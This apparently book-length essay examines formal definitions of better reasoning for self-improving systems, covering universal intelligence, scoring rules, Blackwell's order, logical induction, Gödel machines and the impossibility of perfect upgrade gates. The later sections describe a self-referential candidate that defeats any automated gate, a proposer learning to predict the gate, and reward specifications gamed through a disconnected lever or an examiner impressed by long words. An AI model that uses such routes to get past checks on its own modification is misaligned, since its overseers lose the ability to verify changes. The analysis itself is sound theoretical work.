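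Υ needs no separate utility function because each environment comes with its own rewards. It therefore measures success at all computable goals, most of which nobody has, and weights them by simplicity, not by importance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments of complexity 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An upgrade that turns total failure into total success in one environment of complexity 100 adds 2^−100 to Υ, or about 8 × 10^−31. Losing 10^−27 of the reward in one environment of complexity 10 would more than cancel that gain. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

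No program can compute K in general, so a gate could not calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a test. Uncomputability is an obstacle to using the formula, but the formula is also incomplete.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, formally, on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments, one in which the second bit always repeats the first and one in which it always flips it. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments take 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and the repeater scores four times as much as the flipper. On another machine, the lengths are 5 and 3 bits, and the flipper scores four times as much as the repeater.

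Under the invariance theorem, switching machines changes K by no more than a constant, whatever one is describing, because each machine can simulate the other with a fixed program. In this example, though, two bits are enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple.

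Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. They use a version of Υ in which rewards in the near future count for more, scaled so that every score lies between 0 and 1. For an AIXI built on any reference machine, we can define an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with that AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is divided among all computable environments as before, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. These weights still satisfy the formal requirements because every computable environment has a positive weight.

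Leike and Hutter use the same freedom to choose weights under which any given computable policy, even "do nothing", scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. An AIXI with these weights follows the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so stays above some tiny threshold. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI will keep getting only a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get about half.

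Pure prediction is less vulnerable to the choice of universal machine. Solomonoff induction, the predictor AIXI builds on, observes the next bit whatever it guessed, and changing the machine shifts the upper bound on its mistakes on a computable sequence by only a constant. An agent, however, learns only about the actions it tries. If its prior weights lead it to expect harm from departing from a policy, it never gathers the evidence that this expectation is wrong.

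Without weights, an upgrade can be defined as better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, which is non-regression plus a gain. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no policy is better than any other in this sense. Wherever a new policy first departs from the old one, some computable environment leads up to that situation, then gives the maximum reward forever for the old choice and nothing for the new one. Non-regression is useful on a restricted set of tasks, but over all computable environments, no upgrade that changes what the agent does can satisfy it.

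### The defenders' answer

Attempts to rule out such weights have not gone well. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, and hoped that their results would guide a search for natural ones. Markus Müller tried to find machines that other machines could simulate especially easily by looking for a stable distribution over all machines, and proved that there is none. Another idea is to admit only machines that can simulate, and be simulated by, some agreed machine using short programs, but this requires a way to choose the agreed machine. Requiring short programs in only one direction also gives little protection. If the tiny reward in the last construction is 0.001, the bad machine needs at most 10 extra bits to simulate the good one.

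Ebtekar and colleagues, again including Hutter, have since changed the defence. They now measure the length of a description relative to an *information vantage point*, meaning everything already available to whoever is making the prediction, instead of looking for simplicity in an absolute sense. For example, someone who has a copy of *Hamlet* can describe its whole text with the words "Text of Hamlet". They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that its code already contains extra information about the data. A predictor with next year's sports results written into it would win, but nobody could have chosen it without knowing the results.

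This is a good reason to stop worrying about predictors that win by luck, and it explains why some starting bias is legitimate. It also makes the standard relative, because two evaluators with different information will weight the same environments differently, and both can be right under the theory. The guarantee is about prediction, so it doesn't solve the problem of agents that never try the better action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) rules out an invariance theorem for AIXI.

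### The best program for a given machine

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. Two programs that take the same actions have the same Υ, even if one uses a clever algorithm and the other looks up answers in a huge precomputed table. Faster code therefore raises Υ only if its speed changes what the agent does.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, put the cost of computing at the centre. A program that searches a chess game to the end would find the best move, but it would lose on time long before playing it. So they ask for the best program that a given machine can run. For a machine M and a set E of environments, the value of a program l is

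V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) · U(h(l, M, e)), summed over all e in E,

where p(e) is the probability of environment e, h(l, M, e) is the course of events when M runs l in e, and U rates that course of events. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher value. Such a program must exist if M has finite memory. A computer with 8 megabytes has about 67 million bits, so it can hold at most 2^67,000,000 or so different programs, and at least one of those must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which.

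For upgrades, the comparison V(l′, M, E) > V(l, M, E) settles two matters that a plain average leaves open. The time limit is no longer a separate choice, because h already includes the consequences of slow answers. The baseline is also clear, because both programs run on the same M, so a faster computer can't explain the new version's higher V.

The ranking still depends on the environments. Russell and Subramanian's worked example includes two decision procedures, one that takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5 if it finishes before a deadline, and one that takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7 if it does. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the faster procedure has a 50% chance of finishing in time and an expected score of 0.25, while the slower one has a 30% chance and an expected score of 0.21. If the deadline is spread evenly over 20 seconds instead, the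 expected scores are 0.375 and 0.455. The slower procedure is better whenever the range is longer than 12 seconds.

Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, modelled on complexity theory's notion of an optimal algorithm, and construct programs that have it whatever the time pressure turns out to be. This removes the dependence on deadlines, but not the dependence on how much the answers are worth.

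Russell and Subramanian's main application is a machine that sorts mail, which has to balance letters sent to the wrong bin against letters rejected for a person to handle. Suppose that out of every 100 letters, the old program misroutes 4 and rejects 2, while the new one misroutes 2 and rejects 10. If a misrouted letter is c times as bad as a rejected one, the total harm is 4c + 2 for the old program and 2c + 10 for the new one, so the upgrade is worthwhile only if c is greater than 4. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function U as "external to the agent and its environment", and c is external in the same way because the post office has to supply it, just as the designers of a Gödel machine have to supply its utility function.

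All these definitions are formal. Once someone has specified the environments, their weights and the utility function, "better" is as definite as the specification of binary search, and the remaining difficulty is computing or proving it. But choosing those inputs requires the judgement that was missing from "reasons better", and if they are wrong, the gate will prove the wrong statement. A post office can check its inputs by timing the letters and asking what a misrouted one costs. For a general reasoner, someone would have to estimate how often each kind of problem will come up, including kinds that only the upgraded system will be able to recognise, and decide what a good answer to each is worth.

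## Defining better reasoning as better beliefs

Another approach is to evaluate only a system's beliefs, by measuring how close its probabilities are to the truth. This seems to avoid choosing a utility function, since nobody has to decide how valuable the truth is.

Suppose the theorem prover now gives each conjecture a probability of being true and uses it to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. The upgrade retrains the network that supplies the probabilities, so Φ has to mean that the new probabilities are better than the old ones.

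### Scoring probabilities

A *scoring rule* penalises a probability according to how things turn out. If a system gives a statement probability p, the two best-known penalties are:

- Brier loss: (1 − p)² if the statement is true, and p² if it is false.
- Logarithmic loss: −ln p if the statement is true, and −ln(1 − p) if it is false.

Lower is better for both. Witkowski et al. (2021) trace such rules to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters. Both rules are *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is q minimises its expected loss only by reporting q. For the Brier loss, the expected penalty for reporting p is

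q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p = q.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between p and the truth, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 from reporting 1. A gate with this rule would favour overconfident upgrades. The Forecasting Research Institute published a "Brier Index" for comparing forecasters, and a reader pointed out that it reduces to plain distance for a single question. The institute acknowledged a technical error but argued in an addendum that the ranking on its benchmark, ForecastBench, was unaffected.

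Strictly proper scoring rules can still disagree. Suppose ten statements are all true. System A gives each of them probability 0.6, while System B gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.001.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier loss | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Mean logarithmic loss | 0.51 | 0.70 |

B is the better reasoner by the Brier loss, but A is better by the logarithmic loss. B's loss on its one bad mistake is 0.998 under the Brier rule, which caps each loss at 1, but 6.9 under the logarithmic rule, which has no upper limit.

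Both losses can be read as missed profit. Suppose a bet costs c dollars and pays 1 dollar if the statement is true, and a system buys it whenever p is greater than c. If the statement is true, the system misses a profit of 1 − c at every price above p. Adding up these missed profits with equal weight on every price gives (1 − p)²/2, which is half the Brier loss. Weighting each price c by 1/(c(1 − c)) instead gives −ln p, the logarithmic loss. That weight is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 1,000 at a price of 0.001.

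At prices between 0.001 and 0.6, A buys all ten bets while B misses one. At prices between 0.6 and 0.99, A misses all ten and B still misses only one. Which system does better therefore depends on which prices come up, and choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing how much each kind of decision matters. This reintroduces the utility function, along with something very like the choice of problem distribution.

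In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers note that researchers often find the choice of rule makes little difference, but usually after trying only a few popular rules. When Merkle and Steyvers applied a much wider family of rules to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied greatly from rule to rule. They recommend choosing a rule that suits the domain.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* favours the logarithmic rule for general-purpose use, partly because of how the three rules rank forecasters. With more than two outcomes, the quadratic (Brier) rule can give a better score to the forecast that assigned a lower probability to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. A forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a Brier loss of 0.5 summed over the outcomes, while a forecast of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26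 has a loss of about 0.41. The logarithmic loss depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

A gate can avoid choosing a scoring rule by requiring the new probability to be at least as close to the truth as the old one on every statement. Every rule that adds up losses across statements will then score the new probabilities at least as well as the old ones. But this requirement is non-regression applied to beliefs, and it is just as strict. It would reject both a change from A to B and one from B to A.

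Φ could be the statement that the network's mean logarithmic loss on a list L of conjectures is lower after retraining than before. If mathematicians have already settled every conjecture on L, the gate can calculate both losses and needs no proof. If some are still open, Φ is just as definite, but evaluating it requires the answers that the prover is meant to find.

### When every decision maker agrees

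The statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare *experiments* without choosing which decisions they will inform. An experiment is a procedure that produces a signal whose probability depends on the facts. Here the fact is whether a conjecture is true, and the signal is the network's verdict. One experiment is more informative than another if every decision maker can expect to do at least as well with it, whatever the decision and their prior beliefs.

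No one can check every possible decision, but a theorem makes this unnecessary. The first experiment is more informative than the second exactly when one can reproduce the second by adding noise to the first's results. Kosenko (2021) writes this as B = ΓA, where A and B represent the first and second experiments and Γ is a "garbling" matrix that gives the probability of replacing each of A's signals with each of B's. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

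Suppose the old network correctly judges 80 per cent of true conjectures and 80 per cent of false ones, and the new network correctly judges 90 per cent of each. Anyone with the new network can imitate the old one by reversing its verdict at random one time in eight, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. So no decision maker can be worse off with the new network's verdicts than with the old one's.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent condition, that the better experiment reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. One such measure is q(1 − q), the expected Brier loss of an honest forecaster, and every other proper scoring rule has its own. Blackwell's order therefore ranks two experiments only when all proper scoring rules rank them the same way.

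Often they don't agree. Consider two networks with these chances of giving the verdict "true":

| | True conjectures | False conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | 60% | 0% |
| New network | 100% | 40% |

If half of all conjectures are true, both networks are right 80 per cent of the time. The old network's "true" verdicts are conclusive, and so are the new network's "false" verdicts. Adding noise cannot turn either network into the other, because noise never makes an inconclusive verdict conclusive.

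A journal that gains 1 for printing a true conjecture and loses 10 for printing a false one should prefer the old network. It can print whatever that network endorses and expect to gain 0.3 per conjecture. With the new network, the risk is too high to print anything. A mathematician who gains 1 for abandoning a false conjecture and loses 10 for abandoning a true one should prefer the new network by the same margin. Blackwell's order therefore ranks neither network above the other, and a gate that required a higher Blackwell ranking would reject a switch in either direction.

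The order does suit an upgrade that adds information and discards none. Suppose the new prover reports its old verdict together with the result of testing the conjecture on the first million whole numbers. Deleting the test result recovers the old signal, which proves in one line that the old signal is a garbling of the new one. However, the theorem assumes that the recipient interprets the signals correctly, so a system that received the better signal but drew worse conclusions from it would also count as an upgrade.

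### Letting the new system decide

Before an upgrade, the old system can only form an expectation of how accurate the new one will be on questions that are still open. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines what it takes for one set of probabilities to defer to another. The "experts" it considers include better-informed people, bodies of evidence and objective chances, and an upgraded system could be another.

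The traditional answer, a principle called *Reflection*, is to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning them. This fails if the expert is *modest*, meaning it isn't certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose the old system gives a conjecture probability 0.5, and knows that the new system will give the conjecture 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the old system learns that the new system's probability is 0.9, it should become certain that the conjecture is true, so it should not adopt 0.9 as its own probability.

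Even so, it has every reason to let the new system decide. On a bet that gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, it expects 0 from its own choice and 1 from the new system's. Dorst and colleagues make this preference the definition of deference. They call the condition *Value*:

for every finite set of options, the old system expects at least as much utility from letting the new system choose as from choosing any one of the options itself.

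Their main theorem shows that Value is equivalent to a condition called *Total Trust*. Write E_old(X) and E_new(X) for the two systems' estimates of a quantity X. Then Total Trust requires that

E_old(X | E_new(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

This means that if the old system learns that the new system's estimate is at least t, its own estimate should also be at least t. The theorem assumes finitely many possible states of the world. Dorst and colleagues also prove that each condition holds exactly when the old system expects the new system's estimate of every quantity to be at least as accurate as its own, by every strictly proper measure of accuracy for estimates.

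The word "every" in that last condition matters, as one of their counterexamples shows. The old system gives three possible states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In the first two states, the new system will hold probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and in the third it will agree with the old one. The old system expects the new one to have an equal or lower Brier loss on every statement. Suppose a bet on the first state costs 0.85 and pays 1. The old system would decline it. The new one would buy it in the first two states. By the old system's probabilities, that gains 0.15 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.85 with probability 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.025. A gate that only required a lower expected Brier loss would have accepted this upgrade.

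However, Total Trust on a particular question doesn't require the new system to be perfectly calibrated. In another of their examples, there are four equally likely cases, and the new system is certain and right in two of them. In the other two, it gives a statement probability 0.6 when the old system would give 0.5. The old system should still let it decide every question that depends on that statement, because the gain in the first two cases outweighs the slight overconfidence in the others. Engineers who replace one component need this kind of limited trust. For limited trust, though, Dorst and colleagues proved only that Value implies Total Trust and left the converse as a conjecture.

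Value is attractive as a specification for the retrained network because it covers every decision, so nobody has to supply u, and it uses the old system's own probabilities in place of D. But those probabilities may be what is wrong with the old system. Suppose it gives a false conjecture a probability of 0.99, having already taken into account that the new network will give it 0.05. Learning the new network's figure wouldn't change that probability, so Total Trust fails and the gate rejects the correction. Or suppose the old system assumes that the new network gives true conjectures 0.9 and false ones 0.2, when the reverse is the case. The gate then accepts a network that will mislead the old system on every conjecture. The theorem holds in both cases, because it is about the old system's expectations. It can show that an upgrade is worthwhile according to the old system's probabilities,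 which is useful if the old system has good evidence about the new one, such as a long record of its forecasts.

### Beliefs that nobody can exploit

Applying ordinary probability theory to a theorem prover raises a deeper difficulty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2 in the logician's sense, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of each of them as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It could never be 60 per cent confident of a conjecture, and its reasoning could not improve.

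In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to define good reasoning for systems that haven't yet worked everything out. They note that it is unclear what would count as a solution, and that researchers have instead tended to list properties a good reasoner should have. For example, if it has no quick way to calculate a far-off digit of π, it should assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the digit is a 7. They write that even this property is difficult to state formally.

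"Logical Induction" defines its own criterion using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on day n is the price at which anyone can buy or sell its share that day. A slow theorem prover keeps publishing new theorems. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible losses are limited while its profits grow without bound. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a strategy computable in polynomial time exploits it.

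For example, suppose a program outputs one number for each input, and the reasoner is certain both that the output for input 7 is 0 and that it is 1. A trader can sell one share in each claim, collecting 2 dollars in total and paying out at most 1. If the reasoner makes the same mistake for input 8, input 9 and so on forever, the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop making this mistake, even for inputs on which nobody has run the program.

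Many of the listed properties follow from this one requirement. A logical inductor's probabilities become consistent in the limit, it learns the 10 per cent rule for the digits of π, and it comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the theorem that such reasoners exist, since for any theorem prover supplying the market with theorems, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the criterion.

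The logical induction criterion is a formal standard of good reasoning that needs no utility function and no distribution of problems, and at least one algorithm provably meets it. It would still make a poor Φ for the retrained network, because it guarantees nothing about how well the network would guide the search for proofs next week. A trader who takes a dollar from the reasoner every day for a million days and then never profits again has made a bounded profit, which the criterion permits. The reasoner would still be a logical inductor if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense.

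The criterion also can't rank two systems that both meet it, even if one learns in an hour what takes the other a century. Trust in one's future beliefs doesn't help either, because it applies to the later beliefs of the same algorithm, not to those of a redesigned successor.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't choose what to reason about, and has poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear. They claim only that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

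An engineer could try a finite version, requiring that no trader on a given list makes more than k dollars from the new system by day N. A gate could check this by running the traders against the system on questions that mathematicians settle by then. But the engineer would have to choose the list, k and N, and the system might still make any mistake that no trader on the list exploits.

### Upgrades that add concepts

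All these standards compare beliefs about a fixed set of statements. An upgrade that helps a system to understand more may change the set.

Suppose the old system assigns probabilities to 100 statements, with a mean Brier loss of 0.05. The new system reduces that loss to 0.04 and also assigns probabilities to 900 statements that the old one couldn't formulate, with a mean loss of 0.15. Its mean loss over all 1,000 statements is about 0.14, so by that measure it is worse. Scoring both systems on the original 100 statements shows an improvement but gives the new concepts no credit. Any test of understanding limited to questions in the old vocabulary has the same flaw. Scoring both on all 1,000 requires inventing probabilities for the statements the old system couldn't formulate, and that choice may decide the result. Total Trust has the same problem, because the old system can't estimate a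 quantity it can't describe.

In mathematics the problem is sometimes only apparent. If a prover introduces the notion of a prime number, every statement that uses it can still be written in the old vocabulary, at greater length, because "n is prime" means that n is greater than 1 and has no divisors except 1 and n. A gate can compare the two versions of the prover on the old statements and count the proofs that the new notion makes possible. An idea that the old vocabulary can't define can't be translated this way.

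Philosophers and economists study this as *growing awareness*. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of someone wondering what the local cinema is showing. At first this person considers only French and German films, and only thrillers and comedies. Realising that the language might be easy or difficult splits each old possibility in two, which is called *refinement*. Realising that the film might be a drama adds a new possibility, which is called *expansion*. Standard Bayesian theory describes how to revise beliefs after learning that a statement is true, but it assumes that the person was aware of the statement from the start.

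The best-known proposal is *Reverse Bayesianism*, from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. If P and P⁺ are the probabilities before and after awareness grows, then for any two incompatible basic statements A and B that both had positive probability,

P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

Someone who thought a German film twice as likely as a French one should still think so after remembering that dramas exist.

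This is a formal relational specification that a gate could check, but many different sets of beliefs satisfy it. If the cinema-goer realises that the film might also be Spanish, the rule allows probabilities of 0.3 for French, 0.6 for German and 0.1 for Spanish, but also 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption to narrow the range of permitted beliefs. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the model so that a discovery can also rule out states that once seemed possible.

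Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is also too strong. In one example, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter a friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This suggestion reasonably makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship. Their scientific example is special relativity, which changed physicists' relative confidence in older hypotheses about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. The party is the clearer example, because just thinking of it changes the odds, whereas relativity also had to win acceptance. A gate that enforced Reverse Bayesianism would reject new concepts exactly when they help answer old questions, much as an equivalence check rejects a bug fix.

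A defender of fixed ratios can answer that the example combines two events. First awareness grows and the ratios stay fixed, then ordinary learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the two stages that could count as evidence. They also test a weaker rule, which fixes the old probabilities only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. This rule fails for refinement on the same kind of example, and they leave open whether it holds for expansion. They conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs should survive a growth in awareness.

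Other solutions try to prepare for the new concept. One is to include a *catch-all*, a statement that means "something I haven't thought of", and give it some probability from the beginning. The catch-all keeps the set of possibilities fixed, so the usual scoring rules apply again. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin would base its probability on how limited the agent's awareness has proved in the past. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a statement whose content it can't specify. Even if it can, a probability of 0.1 for "something else" doesn't help a gate distinguish a useful new concept from a useless one.

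*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* also rejects Reverse Bayesianism, and argues that we have to consider the attitudes agents are disposed to have towards statements they aren't yet aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising the possibilities from assigning probabilities to them, and argues that a theory of how to revise the possibilities has to come first. For an upgrade, this would mean working out how the old system's statements correspond to the new system's before comparing any probabilities. Where the new concepts have changed what the old statements mean, someone has to judge whether a proposed correspondence is right.

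The old system, though, has to decide before it has the new concepts. In later work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality strictly constrains how one can expect to respond to growth in awareness that one sees coming, but hardly constrains the response itself. A gate could check the old system's expectations against such constraints, but passing would show only that those expectations are coherent, which they could be whether the new concept is useless or valuable.

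## Accepting an upgrade only when it is proved better

Suppose someone has nevertheless written down a full definition of "better", with a utility function and a description of the world. The strictest rule would then be to accept an upgrade only if it came with a proof that it meets the definition. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this rule to a machine that can rewrite all of its own software. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who used self-referential formulas to show that any consistent formal system covering arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

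### How the Gödel machine works

The machine runs on fixed hardware for a lifetime of T steps. Its initial program, p, has two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about p itself.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designers write into p:

- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
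- reward axioms, which fix the costs of instructions and outputs and the value of certain inputs (one of Schmidhuber's examples adds 3 to the total whenever two particular input bits read 11);
- environment axioms, which limit how the world may respond to the machine's outputs;
- initial-state axioms, which give the contents of the memory at the first step, including the text of p;
- utility axioms, which define the overall goal;
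- the standard axioms of arithmetic, probability theory and string manipulation.

The typical goal is to maximise expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed over all steps τ from now to T.

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. The designers may know only that μ belongs to some set M. They could also choose a different u, such as the worst-case reward or the reward per unit of time.

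To find proofs, the searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A technique builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by appending an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what part of the memory contains at a given time, so it cannot add an invalid step. The searcher gives each technique w a starting probability P(w). In phase i, it runs every technique with P(w) of at least 2^−i for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 can run for one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10.

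A technique can also write a candidate replacement for p, called *switchprog*. The searcher then needs a proof of the *target theorem*, which compares two futures that differ in a single bit of memory, the switchbit:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0).

The machine runs switchprog if the bit is 1 and otherwise continues with p, which keeps searching. The time t₁ lies a little in the future because checking a proof takes time. If the searcher finds its proof before t₁, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ and runs switchprog. The new program may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher, except a few parts of memory that the hardware reserves.

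An upgrade is compared with continuing to search, which is a stricter test than comparing it with p's present performance. For example, a machine might earn 1 for each puzzle it solves, have 1,000,000 steps left, and currently need 100 steps per puzzle, including proof search. Program A would need only 50 steps per puzzle. If the machine keeps searching, though, it will find program B after another 100,000 steps, and B needs only 20. Installing either program takes 2,000 steps.

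| Choice now | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Keep p and switch to B when the searcher finds it | 1,000 + 44,900 = 45,900 |
| Switch to A without a proof searcher | 19,960 |
| Switch to A with a proof searcher that finds B after 100,000 steps | 2,000 + 44,800 = 46,800 |

A without a searcher is twice as fast as p, but the target theorem is true for A only when A has a searcher.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* generalises this. For any formal utility function, if the axioms are consistent, switching after proving a target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the future with the switchbit at 0 already includes every alternative that the searcher would find. The switch is therefore "globally" optimal only relative to the hardware, the axioms and the initial searcher, and there may be a better program that the searcher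 would never find.

A proof that the switch is good holds for the actual machine in its surroundings only if the axioms are true as well as consistent. An axiom that grants a reward of 3 for every press of a lever may contradict none of the other axioms, even if the lever is disconnected. From it, the machine could prove that it should drop everything else and press the lever.

### Who defines "better"

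The utility function u and the environment axioms fully define "better", and a person writes both before the machine starts. Schmidhuber calls the utility function "problem-dependent" and leaves it to whoever sets the problem. Like the value that Russell and Subramanian use to define bounded optimality, u accounts for the time computing takes, but it has no built-in criterion for good reasoning.

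Designers who want a machine to reason better have to decide which inputs will count as evidence that it does. They might have an examiner set the two reward bits to 11 after every convincing argument. The machine would then look for rewrites that provably lead to more 11s. If long words impress the examiner, a rewrite that adds them could be accepted with a valid proof.

An error in u also tends to persist, because the target theorem uses the current utility function. A version with a better conception of good reasoning is accepted only if it scores higher under the old one. Schmidhuber allows the environment axioms to be very weak, for example that the world follows some computable probability distribution, or so strong that the world is completely predictable. Stronger axioms make target theorems easier to prove but are more likely to be false.

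All this concerns choosing the right statement to prove. Schmidhuber accepts that, even with a perfect u and true axioms, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". How many it must ignore depends on the limits of computation and proof, which would remain even if everyone agreed on what "better" meant.

### Rice's theorem

One of these limits concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts these properties with properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, which an algorithm can check by counting.

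An example shows why the theorem applies to being an improvement. Suppose the old program fails at some task, and the candidate runs another program, h, and solves the task once h halts. The candidate is an improvement exactly if h halts. A gate that judged every such candidate correctly would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can.

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. No algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The paper concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. That is too strong as a guide to design. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can build a system that installs a change only with a proof that the property still holds. Its behaviour can keep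 changing while the property persists. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such proof requirements as a sacrifice. The system has to pass up every change that lacks a proof.

Schmidhuber also discusses Rice's theorem, which, taken to an extreme, would mean that a machine can prove only trivial improvements. But he considers the theorem's infinite domains irrelevant to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

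### A candidate that defeats its gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) turn this limit into a result about gates. They deliberately choose a precise score, J(p), which is 1 if program p halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). The gate is a program V that always halts, with V(p, q) = 1 if it accepts replacing p with q and 0 if it rejects the replacement.

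Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following:

1. It computes V(p, q), the gate's verdict on q itself.
2. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and it has rejected an improvement. So no gate that always halts is both sound and complete. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

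The argument works for any score J that depends only on what a program computes, such as expected reward in an environment, provided some program scores higher than another. It also requires the gate V to halt, because if V ran forever on q, q would never output anything.

Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. This task asks for less than judging every candidate. Their list starts with a candidate q and continues with endless copies of p. The candidate runs the searcher on this list, outputs 0 if the searcher chooses q, and outputs 1 if it doesn't. Choosing q is then a mistake, and choosing p or nothing misses the only improvement on the list.

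Moser and colleagues say that their proof methods are classical and that the theorem about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their contribution is to apply these methods to self-improvement and to construct the troublesome candidate explicitly. The paper comes with a version of its three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A candidate is unlikely to behave like q by accident, so the result matters more if whoever proposes upgrades can predict the gate. A proposer might learn to do so by asking for verdicts, watching what the gate accepts, or reading reviewers' comments. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but some such q still exists. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. If a gate always halts and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on each candidate, a deterministic program can follow every possible sequence of tosses, calculate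 the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

The theorem does not cover human judgement, because a gate that relies on a person's judgement is not a computable procedure in the required sense. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. The theorem doesn't rule out that a person would judge better, but it gives no reason to think so.

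### The improvements that proofs miss

A gate that requires a proof with each candidate avoids false approvals, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. The Gödel machine works this way. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes the same requirement for programs that inspect and modify themselves, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

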